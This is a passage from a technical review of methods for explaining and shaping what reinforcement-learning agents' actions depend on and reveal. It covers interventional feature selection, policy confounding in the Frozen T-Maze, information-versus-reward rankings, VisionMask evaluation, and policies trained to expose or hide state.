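In a separate test, the environment contained a real hidden cause. Each selection of features was scored by F1, which combines the share of selected features that are correct with the share of correct features that are selected. The F1 of passive mutual information fell from 0.919 to 0.403, while the interventional method's F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. The hidden cause accounts for only part of the drop, because disturbing the actions without affecting the distractors had already lowered the passive score to 0.724.

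The interventional method also misses some features, because it compares how much features move and not their average level. Liu and colleagues added six features whose average level responded to the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not. On reacher_hard, the method found none of them. With an added test of average levels, it found all six.

A policy can also depend on a feature that the agent can't control. A car can't change a traffic light, but its braking should depend on the light. The method would discard the light, just as it would discard the random bit that determined the best action in Pendharkar's images. The benchmark contains no useful features that the agent can't control. To test whether a policy's actions depend on a feature, the analyst has to change the feature at the policy's input instead of changing the actions.

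### Habits that fail off the usual path

An agent's own behaviour can create a correlation that disappears when something pushes the agent off course. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, the Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, though it can remember past observations.

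A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can reach the right goal without remembering the signal. In the test maze, a patch of ice moves the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO then often failed to choose the correct goal, although both paths existed in the original maze.

In the formal definition, Φ(s) is the part of the state that the agent's representation keeps. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

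$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward on the policy's usual paths. The "do" on the right means that somebody sets these features directly, so that every state with the same values counts, including states the policy never visits. On the usual paths, an agent at the green goal always earns +1. An agent placed there by hand could earn +1 or −1, depending on its signal.

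A simplified version shows why information measures can miss the problem. Suppose one agent chooses its goal from its location and another from the remembered signal, and the two signals are equally likely. With no ice, or ice that always swaps the paths, the two agents produce identical figures:

| Condition | Measure | Agent that reads location | Agent that reads the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
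| No ice | I(choice; signal) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| No ice | I(choice; signal \| location) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ice always swaps the paths | I(choice; signal) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ice always swaps the paths | I(choice; signal \| location) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ice always swaps the paths | Correct choices | 0% | 100% |
| Ice swaps the paths half the time | I(choice; signal \| location) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

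When ice always swaps the paths, the first agent is always wrong, so its choice still reveals the signal perfectly. The two agents' bit values differ only in the last row, which requires situations where location no longer determines the signal.

Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which learns only from its latest behaviour, with DQN, which also learns from a replay buffer of older experience, in three small grid worlds with 10 seeds. PPO's return in the altered worlds first rose with training and then fell as the agent settled on one path, while DQN stayed optimal. In the T-Maze, DQN had the same problem when its buffer was cut from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, but not when it also kept exploring 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the problem in the T-Maze, but random noise wasn't enough in a second world, Key2Door.

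Suau and colleagues checked that the agents ignored the signal by changing only that part of the network's input and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. This test can reveal the habit before the agent encounters ice.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the training signal also matters. Policy-gradient algorithms can weight each action by its expected return Q or by its *advantage*, which subtracts the average value V of the situation. If the agent's estimate of V uses only the features in Φ, the advantage equals

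$$A_\Phi(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a|\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big),$$

where Q̃ is the average return of the other state-action pairs with the same Φ(s). The first factor shrinks the weight of common pairs, so rare ones count for more.

In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Suppose the value function V depends only on location. Under a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time, going through the door with the key has an advantage of 0.006, and going through without it has an advantage of −0.994. A rare failure therefore affects the policy far more than any one of the many easy successes does.

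PPO agents trained on advantages did well in all three altered worlds, while agents trained on Q did badly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, a common default in PPO software, removed the benefit. Suau suggests that this rescaling explains PPO's failures in the earlier study. In the same input-swapping test after 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, agents trained on Q largely ignored the signal except at the start, while agents trained on advantages responded to it throughout. All three worlds were designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks.

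### Many bits and little reward, or the reverse

The number of bits an agent's actions reveal about a feature can be a poor measure of how much that feature helps the agent earn reward. Suppose a warehouse robot repeatedly chooses between two equally good aisles based on the colour of a floor marking, which is red or blue with equal probability. An emergency signal, independent of the colour, comes on at one decision in 1,000 and makes the robot stop. The robot receives 1 unit of reward per decision and loses 5,000 units if it misses an emergency.

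| Feature | Information about the action | Average reward lost per decision if the robot ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of the marking | 0.999 bits | 0 |
| Emergency signal | 0.011 bits | 5 |

The colour carries almost 90 times as much information as the emergency signal, but the robot would lose no reward by ignoring the colour and would lose more than it earns by ignoring the emergency signal. Ranking the features by bits would therefore put them in the wrong order for deciding which sensor needs a backup.

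In Key2Door, the two quantities can diverge as an agent improves. Suau gives the returns at the location next to the door for five policies, and the probability of arriving there with the key. The information column below is a new calculation from those probabilities. The last column shows the extra return an agent without the key can expect from turning back instead of going through the door.

| Probability of the best action | Probability of having no key | Information about the key in the action (bits) | Gain from turning back without the key |
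| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 0.008 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.003 | 0.76 |

Under better policies, the agent almost never reaches the door without the key, so its actions there reveal less about whether it has the key. But when it arrives without the key, noticing this is more useful under a better policy, because the agent is more likely to fetch the key and return. In the altered world, the agent starts every episode next to the door without the key, and an agent that ignores whether it has the key gets no reward for opening the door.

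An analyst can look for such cases by masking the feature in rare situations and measuring the reward there. Shapley values for performance also measure how a feature affects reward, but an average over ordinary episodes will include few or no emergencies.

### Testing explanations on agents and on people

Most tests of an attribution method compare its results with the agent's behavior and don't measure what a person learns from them. *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, applies several such tests to VisionMask, a method that highlights the pixels behind an action in a video game or driving simulation. VisionMask trains a second network to produce a mask for each possible action. The agent should choose an action when it receives only the pixels highlighted for that action, and have no clear preference when it receives only the rest.

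The paper measures faithfulness with accuracy, deletion and insertion scores. Accuracy is how often the highlighted pixels alone lead to the agent's original action. The deletion and insertion scores measure how the agent responds as pixels are removed or added in order of importance. The paper also measures whether small changes to the image alter the explanation (robustness) and whether the explanation concentrates on few pixels (sparseness).

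In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask reached an accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 92.2% for the next best of five other methods. VisionMask is trained for almost exactly what this score measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that aren't. The scores can also conflict. RISE, a method based on random masks, was by far the most robust in that game, but its sparseness was only 2%, compared with 82.3% for VisionMask. Such low sparseness means that RISE gave nearly every pixel the same importance, so its explanations were stable but not very helpful.

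Zuo and colleagues also tested VisionMask on people and report that it helped them understand the agent's decisions and judge how far to trust it. That is encouraging for explanations that highlight pixels, but it doesn't show that people would benefit from a table of information values in bits. A more direct test would be to give engineers a controller with a planted fault and measure whether the information values help them find the fault sooner.

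### Policies that reveal or hide their state

Designers can also control what a policy's actions reveal. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a target while making its position easier to infer. An observer sees only the steering commands, but knows the policy and how the aircraft moves. It uses a Kalman filter to update an estimate of position and velocity after every command. The reward includes a bonus for a small estimation error, so training encourages informative actions without calculating mutual information.

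The aircraft usually circles the target. On a perfect circle, the command is the same everywhere, so it carries 0 bits about where on the circle the aircraft is. The policy trained with the bonus follows a similar path, slightly off centre, and the observer could track the aircraft much better. The median position error after 200 seconds was 1.29 metres, compared with 3.85 metres for the ordinary policy. This comparison favours the ordinary policy, because it leaves out the 31.8% of that policy's runs in which the estimate went far off course. The 80th-percentile task reward hardly changed, at 79.1 compared with 80.1 for the ordinary policy.

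Some of the improvement could have come from longer training, since the policy with the bonus trained for 2.35 million steps and the other for 0.49 million. The observer depended on sequences of commands. The system's local behaviour at any single point was not enough to fully determine the aircraft's position and velocity, so measuring one action at a time could miss most of what the policy reveals.

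Cundy and Ermon worked on the opposite problem in 2020. They penalized I(A;U), the mutual information between an action A and a private variable U, to limit what somebody can learn about U from one action. Removing U from the policy's inputs isn't enough, because other inputs may correlate with it, as a postcode does with race. A policy can also use U even when I(A;U) is 0, as the lean in the balancing controller shows.

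In one experiment, an assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four servers, and the fastest server depends on the owner's private address. An ordinary agent always picks the fastest server, which reveals 1.38 nats about the address, almost the full 2 bits (1.39 nats). The agent trained with the penalty uses its first step to buy a private connection that works well with every server, and then always picks the same server. Its actions reveal 0.0047 nats, and it earns a reward of 8.1 over the ten steps, the most that any policy can earn without revealing the address. An agent with noise added to its value estimates earns 7.5 and reveals 0.11 nats at the highest noise level.

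Even if no single action reveals a private feature, a sequence of actions may. Suppose an agent's first action is a coin toss, and its second repeats the first if a private bit is 0 and reverses it if the bit is 1. Neither action alone reveals anything about the bit, but the two together reveal it. Cundy and Ermon therefore also give a stricter penalty that covers the whole sequence of actions and non-private states.

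How well the penalty works depends on how accurate its estimator is, as Cetin and Celiktutan also found with MINE. In a second task, an agent had to keep a particle near a point while hiding one of its coordinates. Cundy and Ermon estimated the information the agent's actions revealed about that coordinate with a model that assumed normal distributions, and training reduced this estimate to zero. A more flexible estimator showed the information rising again later in the episode, as the coordinate's distribution became less normal.
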